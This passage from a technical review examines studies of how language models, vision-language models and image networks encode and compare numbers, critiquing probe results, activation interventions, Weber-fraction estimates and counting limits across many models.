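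To find out what drove the answers, the researchers measured each model's preference for the first quantity over the second. They then tried to predict that preference from different pieces of information using a weighted sum. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²) for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. "Near equality" means a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction, so the larger quantity is up to about 1.6 times the smaller.

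| Information used | All pairs | Near equality |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| The two lengths on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Size of the numeral difference and of the unit difference | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on rough cues, mainly about numerals and units, than on exact conversion to one scale. Most of the contrast between 0.76 and 0.02 comes from how the researchers set up the test, so it is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems.

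### Why the true margin explains so little near equality

A variable can't explain much variation if it hardly varies. Suppose a model's preference rose in a straight line with the true margin, plus unrelated variation, and the margin explained 69 per cent of the variation across all pairs. If the margins of all pairs had a standard deviation of 2, restricting the test to margins between −0.2 and 0.2 would cut it to about 0.12, and the margin would then explain less than 1 per cent of the variation. With an initial standard deviation of 1, it would explain about 3 per cent. A model that did use the true margin would therefore produce roughly the reported 0.02, so this result is not evidence against such a model.

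The third row of the table supports this reading. It uses the same two cues as the last row, but with their actual sizes, and reaches only 0.06 near equality. So the large gap comes mainly from using the direction of a difference instead of its size. If the model's preference levels off quickly once one side is ahead, direction would predict it better than size, whichever quantities the model compares. A fair comparison for the last row would be the direction of the true margin, but the researchers did not include it in any of their predictions.

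Pairs with the same unit may also raise the score of 0.76. Between 1.2 m and 1.3 m, the longer length has the larger numeral, so if a model compared the lengths correctly, its answers would also match the numeral cue. If the researchers drew numerals evenly on a logarithmic scale and chose units at random, about 39 per cent of metric pairs near equality would have the same unit, and strong, correct preferences on those pairs would account for part of the score.

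The cues also worked less well when the researchers mixed metric and imperial lengths. Near equality, predictions based on the direction of the two differences alone had an R² of −0.06, which is worse than always guessing the average. One likely reason is that some of these units are close in size. A metre is only 9 per cent longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger barely helps to tell which length is greater. Adding the rough size of each difference raised the R² to 0.30, and a much broader set of cues reached 0.64.

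The remaining result is moderately strong. For lengths or masses within one system of units, knowing which numeral is larger and which unit is larger predicts a model's preferences well, even where the correct answer depends on small changes in value. A model that relied only on those two comparisons would treat 110 cm against 1.2 m the same as 130 cm against 1.2 m, so it would get one of them wrong.

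### Changing the numeral and unit differences separately

The interventions test how the model puts the comparison together. There are two ways to group the terms of the margin:

Convert, then compare: (log *r*₁ + log *s*₁) − (log *r*₂ + log *s*₂)

Compare the parts, then combine: (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

Sasaki and colleagues trained a search procedure to find one set of directions in the hidden state for the numeral difference and another for the unit difference. They then replaced the activity along each set with activity from a different question. For example, they might take the numeral difference from "500 cm or 2 cm", which favours the first quantity by 2.4, and the unit difference from "7 cm or 7 km", which favours the second by 5. If the model combines the two, it should choose the second quantity.

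In Qwen3-4B-Base, the answer matched the prediction in 88 to 96 per cent of cases at the four layers for which the researchers give exact figures, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model first has all the information it needs. Interventions based on the two converted lengths also beat chance but did consistently worse. This ranking held across models, sets of units, two wordings of the question, and different numbers of directions.

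This is good evidence that the model can compare the parts first and then combine the results. It does not show that the combination is crude, because the researchers calculated the expected answer from the exact sizes of both differences. Those differences add up to the true margin, so a model that followed the second formula exactly would never make a mistake. The researchers accept that neither their predictions nor their interventions uniquely identify the mechanism. Searching over as many as 1,024 directions also gave them considerable freedom to find something that works.

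### A distance effect without a common scale

Conflicting cues can make close comparisons harder even in a system that never places the two quantities on one scale. One crude rule for comparing metric lengths with different units is to ignore the numerals and choose the quantity with the larger unit. The table shows how often this rule would be right if the units were millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres, and the numerals were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10,000.

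| Larger length ÷ smaller length | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |

The rule uses no magnitudes and has no noise, yet its accuracy rises steadily with the ratio of the longer length to the shorter. When two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger unit must have the smaller numeral, so the unit and numeral cues always conflict. When one length is vastly greater than the other, it usually also has the larger unit. The distance effect comes entirely from how often the rule's cue is right at each distance.

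Real models do much better than this rule, since their accuracy drops mainly when the two quantities are nearly equal. A more realistic rule would weigh the sizes of both differences but get the weights slightly wrong, as in the earlier example of 900 metres and 1 kilometre. These errors matter when the units differ and two large differences nearly cancel, which can't happen when the units are the same.

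That difference suggests a better test than accuracy alone. The lengths 110 cm and 120 cm differ by the same amount as 110 cm and 1.2 m. If a model converts both lengths to a common scale and errs only because of noise on that scale, the two pairs should be equally hard, but if conflicting cues cause the errors, the second pair should be much harder. Plotting errors against the two differences, as Sasaki and colleagues did, can't distinguish these explanations by itself, because the cues cancel in the same region where the quantities are nearly equal.

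Researchers who study people also have to separate a cause from something correlated with it. *Length is not all that matters* tested whether people find it easier to compare numbers of different lengths when the length and the digits favour the same answer. Agreement between these cues correlated with the ratio of the two numbers at about 0.9. But the effect of agreement disappeared when people saw the same pairs without any equal-length pairs mixed in. An automatic response to ratio should not depend on which other pairs appear in the session, so the researchers concluded that ratio was not the cause.

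Models' handling of units is therefore more like the compatibility effect than like a single mental number line. In both cases, parts of a quantity seem to influence the answer separately, and conflict between them makes the answer worse. There is some evidence that people also respond to a numeral apart from its unit. *Quantity processing of Chinese numeral classifiers* reports an experiment in which people saw Chinese phrases made of a numeral and a measure word, and judged which was printed in larger type. The value of the numeral alone interfered with their judgments, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

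People who have time can also convert both quantities to the same unit, and so can models that write out their reasoning. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B converted the first length to 45.97 mm and answered correctly. When it compared 53.358 cm with 0.047 mm, it also converted the units but added that the second length was a tiny fraction of a millimetre, so the first was "way larger". The evidence for separate cues comes from models that had to answer immediately, and it may not apply to the same models when they can reason in writing.

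## Studies that measure inner code and answers in the same models

The interventions on Qwen2.5-7B connect a position on a line to the model's answers. But the model got every question right, so those experiments can't show whether a human-like scale produces human-like mistakes. Testing that requires measuring the scale and the mistakes in the same model, as two studies did in 2026. In both, models answered some questions much less accurately than their hidden states would suggest.

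### A logarithmic code in three models

In his study of Weber's law, Cacioli published his hypotheses and criteria before collecting any data, so he could not drop failed hypotheses without readers noticing. He mainly tested the versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, and later added Qwen2.5-7B. All three models have about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

He placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences. He checked whether the distances between these averages followed the differences between the numbers or between their logarithms. The logarithms fitted better at every main layer (roughly the second half of each network). In Llama's best layers, logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distances, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for an evenly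 spaced scale. In Qwen's middle main layers, they explained up to 54 per cent. Logarithms also fitted better than even spacing in Llama and Mistral for durations from one second to a year and for distances from 1 metre to 1,000 kilometres.

The test numbers can't distinguish a continuous scale from a code based on how numerals look, though. All of them except 15 and 150 are a single digit, alone or followed by zeros. If a network recorded only the first digit and the length, with 1 to 9 at positions 1 to 9, 10 to 90 at positions 10 to 18, and 100 to 900 at positions 19 to 27, the positions of Cacioli's 26 numbers would correlate at 0.99 with their logarithms. He controlled for length but not for the first digit. Such a code would still roughly measure magnitude, but a network could build it from how the numerals are written.

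### How well the same models compared numbers

Llama and Qwen chose the larger of two ordinary numerals 99.9 per cent of the time, which left almost no errors to analyse. Cacioli therefore made the main test harder by wording the two quantities differently, as in "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". The 1,500 pairs used six ratios of larger to smaller quantity, from 1.05 to 3.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
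|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary numerals | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Correct, different wordings | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Weber fraction | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 95% interval | 0.04 to 0.36 | – | 0.04 to 1.53 |
| Correct, durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | – |
| Correct, distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | – |

Weber fractions of 0.20 and 0.18 are typical of adults, but the intervals are too wide to support a strong conclusion. Qwen's interval includes values worse than 1.0, the Weber fraction researchers have reported for six-month-old babies.

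A single figure also doesn't show that Llama's accuracy curve looks unlike a person's. Llama was right on 75 per cent of pairs that differed by 5 per cent, and on 89 per cent of pairs in which one number was three times the other. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would get about 57 per cent of the close pairs right and more than 99.9 per cent of the distant ones. Llama's accuracy rises with the ratio, but its errors on distant pairs need another explanation, such as misreading "three dozen".

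Cacioli also tested whether the ratio of the numbers predicted errors better than their difference did. It did for Llama and Qwen, but not for Mistral. The p-values he gives for Llama and Qwen (0.006 and 0.001) are doubtful because they match the results of a test for adding a predictor to a model, but he was comparing two alternative predictors.

Mistral scored 50 per cent on ordinary numerals because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the logarithmic scale but cannot use it to answer. His other results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Mistral got three-quarters of the harder questions right, and 99.4 per cent of the ordinary comparisons in a later part of the same study. It scored at least 99.9 per cent in his work on digit boundaries. The prompt format is a more likely cause of the low score. Accuracy was 50 per cent in the format he originally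 registered, and rose once he labelled the options A and B and used each model's chat format.

### Durations and distances

Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, although their hidden states arranged both on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli presents this as his clearest evidence that an orderly inner scale does not guarantee correct answers. However, the pairs mixed units, as in "1 year" against "200 days", so the models may have failed to convert them. His own check supports this explanation, because hidden states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit.

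His published plan was to switch to a single unit if this happened, but he did not run that test. He reasoned that models performing at chance were compromised in these domains whatever the format. This was an assumption, and the single-unit test would have settled whether it was true.

Models can do better than guessing when units are mixed. All seven models in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, accurately compared lengths in different units when the lengths were far apart. If Cacioli's durations and distances had the same ratios as his numbers, from 1.05 to 3, they were in or near the range where those seven models also struggled.

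Five of the seven models had not been trained to follow instructions. This counts against Cacioli's suggestion that a model needs such training before it can turn its number scale into answers. He based the suggestion on the version of Llama 3 8B without this training, which had an equally clear scale but scored 50 per cent on his multiple-choice questions. Such a model may only need an unfinished sentence to complete, such as one ending in "The answer is".

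Cacioli also calls the logarithmic arrangement "necessary but not sufficient" for comparing magnitudes. Every model he studied had the arrangement, so he could not test whether it is necessary. He would have needed a model without it, or a way to erase it and see whether comparisons failed.

### Shifting the magnitude direction

Cacioli then tried to change the model's answers by altering its hidden state. He trained a probe to predict a number's logarithm from that state, which gave him a direction, and shifted the state along it while the model answered 200 comparison questions. As a control, he also shifted the state by the same amount in ten random directions.

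His planned test used ordinary numerals, and it failed because the models were too accurate on them for a push to change much. The results below come from an exploratory repeat with the harder wordings.

| | Average change in answer probability (percentage points) | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.1 | 1.2 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 | 2.9 times |
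| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.1 | 2.3 times |

The logarithmic pattern was strongest in layers 23 and 22. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest number scale are not the ones that carry out the comparison.

Cacioli reports conflicting figures for Llama's layer 23. His table gives 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but his discussion gives 0.011, against 0.009 for random directions. One figure probably has a misplaced decimal point, since both fit the reported ratio of 1.2 (0.011/0.009 or 0.0011/0.0009). If the larger figure is right, the late push had 40 per cent of the effect of the early one, but random pushes had almost as much effect as the late push.

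In Mistral, the advantage over random directions hardly fell between the two layers. All pushes, including the random ones, had less effect in the later layer, which suggests that they may have been too small there. In his study of digit boundaries, Cacioli scaled each push by the size of the probe's weights. Hidden states usually get larger from layer to layer, so a probe needs smaller weights to read the same range of values from them. If he used the same scaling here, the pushes were probably smaller in the later layer, even though its larger states would need larger pushes.

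The models might also finish comparing the numbers before the later layers. Hindupur and colleagues traced the comparison in Qwen2.5-7B to layers 14 and 15 of 28. If Llama and Mistral work similarly, changing a number's position at layer 22 or 23 would be too late to affect the answer, even if a probe can still read that position clearly.

The direction itself may also be wrong. Each hidden state has 4,096 values and Cacioli had only 26 numbers, so a probe could fit them perfectly even with shuffled targets, and his did fit perfectly at every layer. He checked that the main line of variation among the hidden states correlated with the logarithms at more than 0.8, but he tested only one direction per layer, and many others would have fitted the 26 numbers just as well.

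Hindupur and colleagues ran into both difficulties. A direction they fitted on 16 examples worked on all 16 but on only 69 per cent of new ones, so they used 128 instead. They also had to search for the direction that controlled the answer at the first number, because the main direction of variation there had little effect. Cacioli's weak late effects are therefore poor evidence that the late layers do not use magnitude. The early effect in Llama was small, but it is more convincing because it grew steadily with the size of the push and clearly exceeded the effects of random pushes.

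### 5.7 × 10² or 580

Yuchi and colleagues studied a task with a much larger gap between hidden states and answers. They asked models which of two numbers was larger when only one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² (570) and 580. The models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation.

They trained probes on 8,000 such pairs, using the hidden state at the end of the question, and tested them on 1,600 new pairs. To get the models' own answers, they showed each model one solved example and then asked the question. GPT-4.1 was right 94.2 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 92.1 per cent, but only OpenAI can probe those two models. The table gives the percentages for seven open models, including those for their answers after further training on the same 8,000 pairs.

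| Model | Probe | Answers | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
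| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Yuchi and colleagues summarize their reading of the first two columns in their title, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. But the probe learned from 8,000 labelled examples, while the model was given one. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, the average gap between them shrank from 39 percentage points to 5, and Llama-3.1 did slightly better than its probe.

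Some of the failures also reflect how the models followed the solved example in the prompt. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, whatever the values were. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched entirely to naming the first number, and Mistral did so in part. (The paper is inconsistent about which position originally held the right answer.) With up to five examples, every model improved, and this bias disappeared in Llama-2 and Mistral. The probes read hidden states from a prompt with no example, so the bias could not have affected them.

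The probes may also have reached their high accuracy by relying on the first one or two digits instead of overall magnitude. The researchers generated pairs separately for each length from two to nine digits. If both numbers in a pair have the same length and every value is equally likely, their first digits differ in eight pairs out of nine. Comparing only the first digits, and guessing when they match, would therefore give the right answer 94.4 per cent of the time. Comparing the first two digits would raise this to 99.4 per cent, which is better than any of the probes. The method also works across notations, because 5.7 × 10² and 570 both start with a 5.

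### Accuracy by ratio

Close numbers were hard for every method, but harder for some than for others. A factor of 2 in the table means one number is twice the other.

| Method | Accuracy on close pairs |
|---|---|
| Open models' answers, with up to five examples | About chance when the numbers are within 7% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, with up to five examples | 75 to 85% when the numbers are within 7% |
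| Probe estimates each number, and the researchers compare the estimates | Falls below a factor of 2, and reaches chance within about 15% |
| Probe trained to say which number is larger | Also falls, but less, and much less in four of the seven models |

The two GPT models also made some errors on numbers that were far apart, which a blurry scale alone would not explain. The open models also did worse on longer numbers, but their probes did not.

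The contrast between the two kinds of probe matters because a hidden state can contain both numbers without the model having compared them. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, 570 is 9.155 and 580 is 9.180. If the hidden state contains both values, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other to find which number is larger, in which case the probe does the comparing. For the four models where the direct probe was much better on close pairs, Yuchi and colleagues infer that the models compare the numbers internally. That is plausible, but a probe that picked up individual digits could also beat one that subtracts two rough magnitudes.

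Another result suggests why mixed notation is difficult. For Mistral, a magnitude probe trained on both notations explained over 99.8 per cent of the variation. A probe trained only on ordinary notation explained 56 per cent when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34 per cent when tested on ordinary notation. The model may represent the two notations along partly different directions, which a probe trained on both can accommodate but the model's own comparison step may not. Yuchi and colleagues give a more mundane explanation, that training on one kind of text provides too little information to identify the right direction. Magnitude was also harder to read in real text. Mistral's typical error was 2.3 per cent on the artificial questions but 19 per cent on numbers in scientific papers, even though the researchers trained a separate probe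 on such papers.

### Training the probe and the model together

Yuchi and colleagues tested whether better hidden states lead to better answers by fine-tuning the models on two goals at once. One was to write the right answer, and the other was to make it easy for a probe, 90 per cent of the way through the network, to tell which number was larger:

Total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

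Adding the probe's loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning and removed 38 per cent of the remaining errors. Half of the gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Out of 1,600 questions, Llama-2 answered the equivalent of two more correctly and Llama-3.1 ten fewer. The paper does not report how much results would vary if the training were repeated.

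The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge of numbers causes better answers. The experiment does not quite support this, because the probe's target was the answer itself, so training targeted the same answer both at the output and just before it. When the researchers instead rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the magnitudes, answers did not improve. They suspect that those probes were already too accurate to leave room for improvement, but the result still does not support their conclusion.

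### What would show that a model uses what a probe finds

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives three reasons why a successful probe may mislead. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, later layers may never use the information, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. First digits in Yuchi and colleagues' pairs could be an example of the first problem, the number scale in Cacioli's late layers of the second, and his perfect fit to 26 numbers of the third.

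Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that a probe can find information that a network does not use and miss information that it does. They studied a network that counts objects in pictures, and swapped its hidden states between images with different numbers of shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total with over 90 per cent accuracy from the image patches that contained shapes, but swapping those patches did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, yet swapping one could change the answer from 1 to 2.

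A probe's largest weights also don't show which features most affect a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a language model treats a statement as true. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by how active they were.

For mixed notation, a convincing test would use the same prompt for the probe and the answer. It would then copy the activity along the probe's direction from a question where the first number is larger into one where the second is larger. This should switch the answer, while copying activity along random directions should not. Yuchi and colleagues did not intervene on hidden states while the models were answering.

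### Replications and larger models

Other teams have found roughly logarithmic number scales, but no independent group appears to have repeated Cacioli's combination of measurements or Yuchi and colleagues' comparison of probes with answers. Cacioli's later paper on noise reused the hidden states from his Weber study, so it is not a replication of the logarithmic pattern. The open models in both studies are small by current standards.

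The closest evidence from larger models concerns other tasks. The study of mixed units included a model with 32 billion parameters, but it did not compare a probe's accuracy with the model's. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) made that comparison for grammar, including sentences such as "Ann promised Tom to leave", where Ann is the one leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe was right every time and the model was right 79 per cent of the time. Applying the model's own output layer to the hidden state, instead of a trained probe, also gave 79 per cent accuracy.

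The gap is therefore not limited to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at least in grammar. GPT-4.1 scored 94 per cent on numbers, which leaves much less room for a gap there. Measuring any remaining gap would require an open model of similar ability.

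## Tests with dots, pictures and lists of items

Unlike a prompt that contains the numeral 8, a picture of eight apples or a list with the letter "a" in it eight times requires a network to work out how many there are before it can compare or report the number. Mistakes can come from working out the number or from comparing or reporting it. With pictures, a network could also judge total area or other visual cues instead of number, as people can in dot tasks.

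### Image networks that learned without numbers

Researchers first looked for a sense of number in networks that only process images. In *Emergence of a "Visual Number Sense" in Hierarchical Generative Models*, Stoianov and Zorzi (2012) trained a small network to reconstruct images from its own internal activity. The 51,200 training images contained up to 32 objects of varying size, with no labels giving the number of objects. Some units still came to track that number. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that their activity changed steadily in one direction as the number rose, like the activity of some cells in animals' parietal cortex.

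The cells that Nieder and Miller recorded in monkeys each respond most to one preferred number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for similar units in a network that had learned to recognise objects in 1.2 million photographs. They showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 items, in three sets. The first set had ordinary dots, the second had dots with a constant total area and average spacing, and the third had mixed shapes inside an outline of constant size. A unit counted as number-selective if its activity differed significantly between numbers but not between sets. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) met both criteria.

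Each of these units responded most to one number, its preferred number, and less to numbers further from it. The response curves were wider for larger preferred numbers on a linear axis, but nearly constant in width on a logarithmic one. A symmetric bell curve fitted better on any of three compressed scales than on a linear scale, but the fits on those three scales did not differ significantly. As with the monkeys, this is evidence that the scale is compressed, but not that it is logarithmic in particular.

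Some of the units may not have been tuned to a number. Nearly a third of all the units preferred 1, the smallest number in the test. Nasr and colleagues fitted straight lines to check for units whose activity simply rises or falls with number, and found few with an R² above 0.5. But a unit whose activity is proportional to one divided by the number keeps falling from 1 to 30 and has an R² of only 0.46, so it would pass as tuned to 1.

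Nasr and colleagues then trained a second, very small network to judge whether two images had the same number of items, using only the selected units. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It showed a distance effect and a size effect, although its task was to match numbers, not to pick the larger one.

### Number or area

Zhang and Wu, in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the search for number-selective units with more images. Nasr and colleagues had used seven images for each combination of number and set. With 20, only about 2 per cent of the units qualified as number-selective, and with 80, none did. With the original seven, 12.8 per cent of units in an untrained network qualified, and their response curves also resembled those of the monkeys' cells. Zhang and Wu conclude that the object-recognition network has no number sense. Reviewers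 for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) generally thought it important to publish the flaw in the original analysis.

The flaw is real, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. If the units were responding at random, about 1 per cent would pass however many images the researchers used, because the threshold for an effect of number was p < 0.01. A fall to zero therefore suggests that the units responded to something besides number. To pass, a unit had to show no significant difference between the three sets, and with enough images even a tiny influence of area or spacing becomes significant. This is good evidence that the network has no pure number detectors, but many of its units could still respond mainly to number.

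Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, reported much the same result for untrained networks but drew the opposite conclusion. They shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an image network, and still found number-selective units. They suggest that newborn animals could have a number sense without learning, an argument the group developed in a full paper in 2021. Both teams' results imply that a network doesn't need to learn about objects to develop such units. Learning may matter more for realistic pictures, since *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that groups of units represent number differently in trained and untrained versions of AlexNet.

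Training a network on number doesn't remove the influence of other cues either. Zhang and Wu trained the same design to name the number of items, and it was right 95.6 per cent of the time on images like those in training. When the size of the items varied 50 per cent more than in those images, it was right 95 per cent of the time for one item, but only 61 per cent for 16 and 36 per cent for 30.

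People are influenced by such cues, so freedom from them may be the wrong standard for a network. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) measured this influence in 40 people and 144 networks, using the same images for both. The networks first learned from unlabelled images, much as Stoianov and Zorzi's had, and a simple added layer then learned to pick the image with more dots.

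The researchers worked out how strongly number, dot size and spacing each influenced the choices, and expressed the result as a direction. An angle of 0° from number would mean that only number affected the choices.

| | Angle from number | Angle from total perimeter of the dots |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after one pass through the images | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

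After one training pass, the networks' choices followed the combined length of the dots' outlines more closely than their number. With more training, number became the main influence, and Testolin and colleagues point to a similar change between four-year-olds and adults. Only 5 of the 40 people were not biased by size or spacing, so on this measure the fully trained networks were less biased than adults. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* investigates whether limits on a network's capacity could explain why people's Weber fractions differ.

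### Counting objects in pictures

Chatbots that answer questions about pictures use vision-language models, in which an image network passes its output to a language model that writes the answer. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, tested seven open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on 10,800 artificial images of apples, butterflies or human figures. The images came in six versions:

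- objects of constant size, so that their total area rises with their number
- objects that shrink as their number rises, so that their total area stays constant
- objects packed inside an outline of constant length
- plain coloured silhouettes
- coloured dots
- grey dots

The models had to choose from the 12 numbers that appeared in the images: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. Four models were right 78 per cent of the time on average. The other three averaged 21 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing, and tended to repeat a few answers whatever the picture showed.

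The table compares the four stronger models with a calculation for a human-like scale. The calculation assumes logarithmic positions with a Weber fraction of 0.15, no overall tendency to guess high or low, and a choice of the nearest option.

| Number of objects | Stronger models, correct | Stronger models, average error as a share of the number | Human-like scale, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 2% | 81% |
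| 5 to 18 | 86% | 4% | 81% |
| 29 to 100 | 52% | 17% | 85% |

With up to four objects, the models come close to human subitizing, the ability to recognize small numbers at a glance, but they still made a mistake about one time in 20. The single noisy scale in the table does not include subitizing. The models may not have a separate process for small sets, because a model whose accuracy fell gradually as the number of objects grew would produce the same figures.

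With larger sets, the models' errors don't grow in proportion to the number, as people's do. If they did, the third column would stay roughly constant from 5 upwards, but it quadruples. Some of this increase arises because every model consistently tended to answer too low above 50. The typical mistake was probably to choose the next option down, since the stronger models' wrong answers were off by 34 per cent on average, and choosing 29 for 46 is off by 37 per cent. The wide spacing of the options also hides small errors, because a model that took 46 objects for 50 would still choose 46.

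Total area does not seem to explain the stronger models' success. They scored 78 per cent when area rose with the number of objects and 79 per cent when it stayed constant. The weaker models improved from 20 to 32 per cent when it stayed constant, but this doesn't show that area had misled them when it varied. To keep the total constant, the researchers drew a single object 500 pixels wide and each of 100 objects 50 pixels wide. The number could therefore be worked out from the size of any one object, and the larger objects in small groups may also have been easier to see.

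In an earlier experiment, some models' errors didn't grow with number, but the models had probably not learned the task, so the result isn't evidence of how they represent number. *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs* (Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) used images in which up to ten dots had been added to an initial 10, 100 or 1,000, and asked how many were new. People's errors were larger with 100 or 1,000 initial dots than with 10. Versions of Llama 3.2-Vision that the researchers had trained for the task were off by 3.1 to 3.2 dots on average in all three cases. Picking a number from 1 to 10 at random would be off by 3.3 on average, and always answering 5 would be off by only 2.5.

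### Where a vision-language model loses the number

Fu and colleagues also trained probes to read the number of objects from each layer. In both the stronger and the weaker models, the probes worked well from the early layers of the image network through to its end. In the language model, the probes could still read the number in the stronger models but became less accurate towards the output in the weaker ones. The researchers conclude that the differences in counting arise mainly after the image network.

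The researchers trained the probes on the coloured dots, which were all the same size, so the coloured area was proportional to the number. A probe that read only area would have done just as well. Repeating the analysis on the images with constant total area would help, though a probe could then infer the number from object size. The contrast between the two groups is more convincing because both saw the same images, but the researchers did not change any internal activity to test whether the answers would change too.

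### Counting long lists

A list of identical items is the nearest equivalent of a dot array for a model that reads text. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan tested how far 205 models could count the letter "a" in lists such as "a, a, a". They defined a model's limit as the length beyond which it was no longer right most of the time. The median limit was 50 items. The highest was 627, for a version of Claude Opus 4, while the newer Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

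As the number of items grew, accuracy usually stayed near 100 per cent and then fell from above 80 to below 20 per cent over a range about a tenth the size of the limit. A person estimating without counting would not show this sudden drop. With a Weber fraction of 0.15, they would give the exact number about 13 per cent of the time for 20 items and 5 per cent for 50.

The limit also depended on details unrelated to number. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. In 77 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, the median change in the limit with reasoning was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens.

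Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers or missed the true count by a round amount. The clearest case was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which made 47 errors past its limit when it answered in ordinary numerals. In 32 of them, the answer was exactly 100 too low, so the last digit was right. Answers were also exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors when the model had to answer in words, and in 42 of 58 when it had to write each digit separately. For example, it answered "one hundred ninety-seven" for a list of 297 items. When asked for only the last digit, it was right for 233 of 240 lists, the longest of which had 479 items.

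Human estimates scatter around the true value. Shown 297 items, a person with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would answer between about 250 and 340 roughly two-thirds of the time. The last digit would be right about one time in ten, and fewer than one answer in 1,000 would be exactly 197. A noisy position on a number line can't produce Gemini's errors, because noise large enough to shift an answer by a hundred would also make the last digit random. The errors would make more sense if the model represented hundreds and units separately, as the digit codes found in other models would allow.

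But Gemini 3.7 Flash typically wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each answer, so it may have dropped a hundred while keeping a written tally. A person counting a jar of coins in groups could make the same slip. So these errors are unlike the ones people make when estimating, but they may not differ from the ones people make when counting. A written tally can't explain all errors of round numbers, though, because Gemma 4 26B answered immediately and its most common mistake, in 11 of 49 errors, was to be exactly ten too low.

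Lists pose a version of the area problem, because a list of identical items gets longer as the count rises. In tests of six open models, Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing the target item with others. Probes could read the count and the length along nearly perpendicular directions. But the models' immediate answers were right only 10 to 48 per cent of the time, even at counts they handled easily in lists of identical items. The models may normally rely partly on length, or mixed lists may be harder for some other reason.

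As in the weaker vision-language models, information about number faded between the early layers and the output. When lists of identical items went past a model's limit, the estimate from an early-layer probe still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. Dai and Fan also shifted the encoded count at every item from the middle layers onward. This changed the answers of three of the six models, but had little effect once the list was longer than the model's limit.

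## Whether human-like methods are easier to explain

An explanation of how a model compares numbers is useful if it lets someone predict what the model will do with new numbers, or after a change to its internal activity. A full list of the network's weights doesn't allow this, because nobody can reason through billions of values. A human-like method seems easier to explain, since psychologists have spent decades developing theories of how people compare numbers.

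### What psychology supplies

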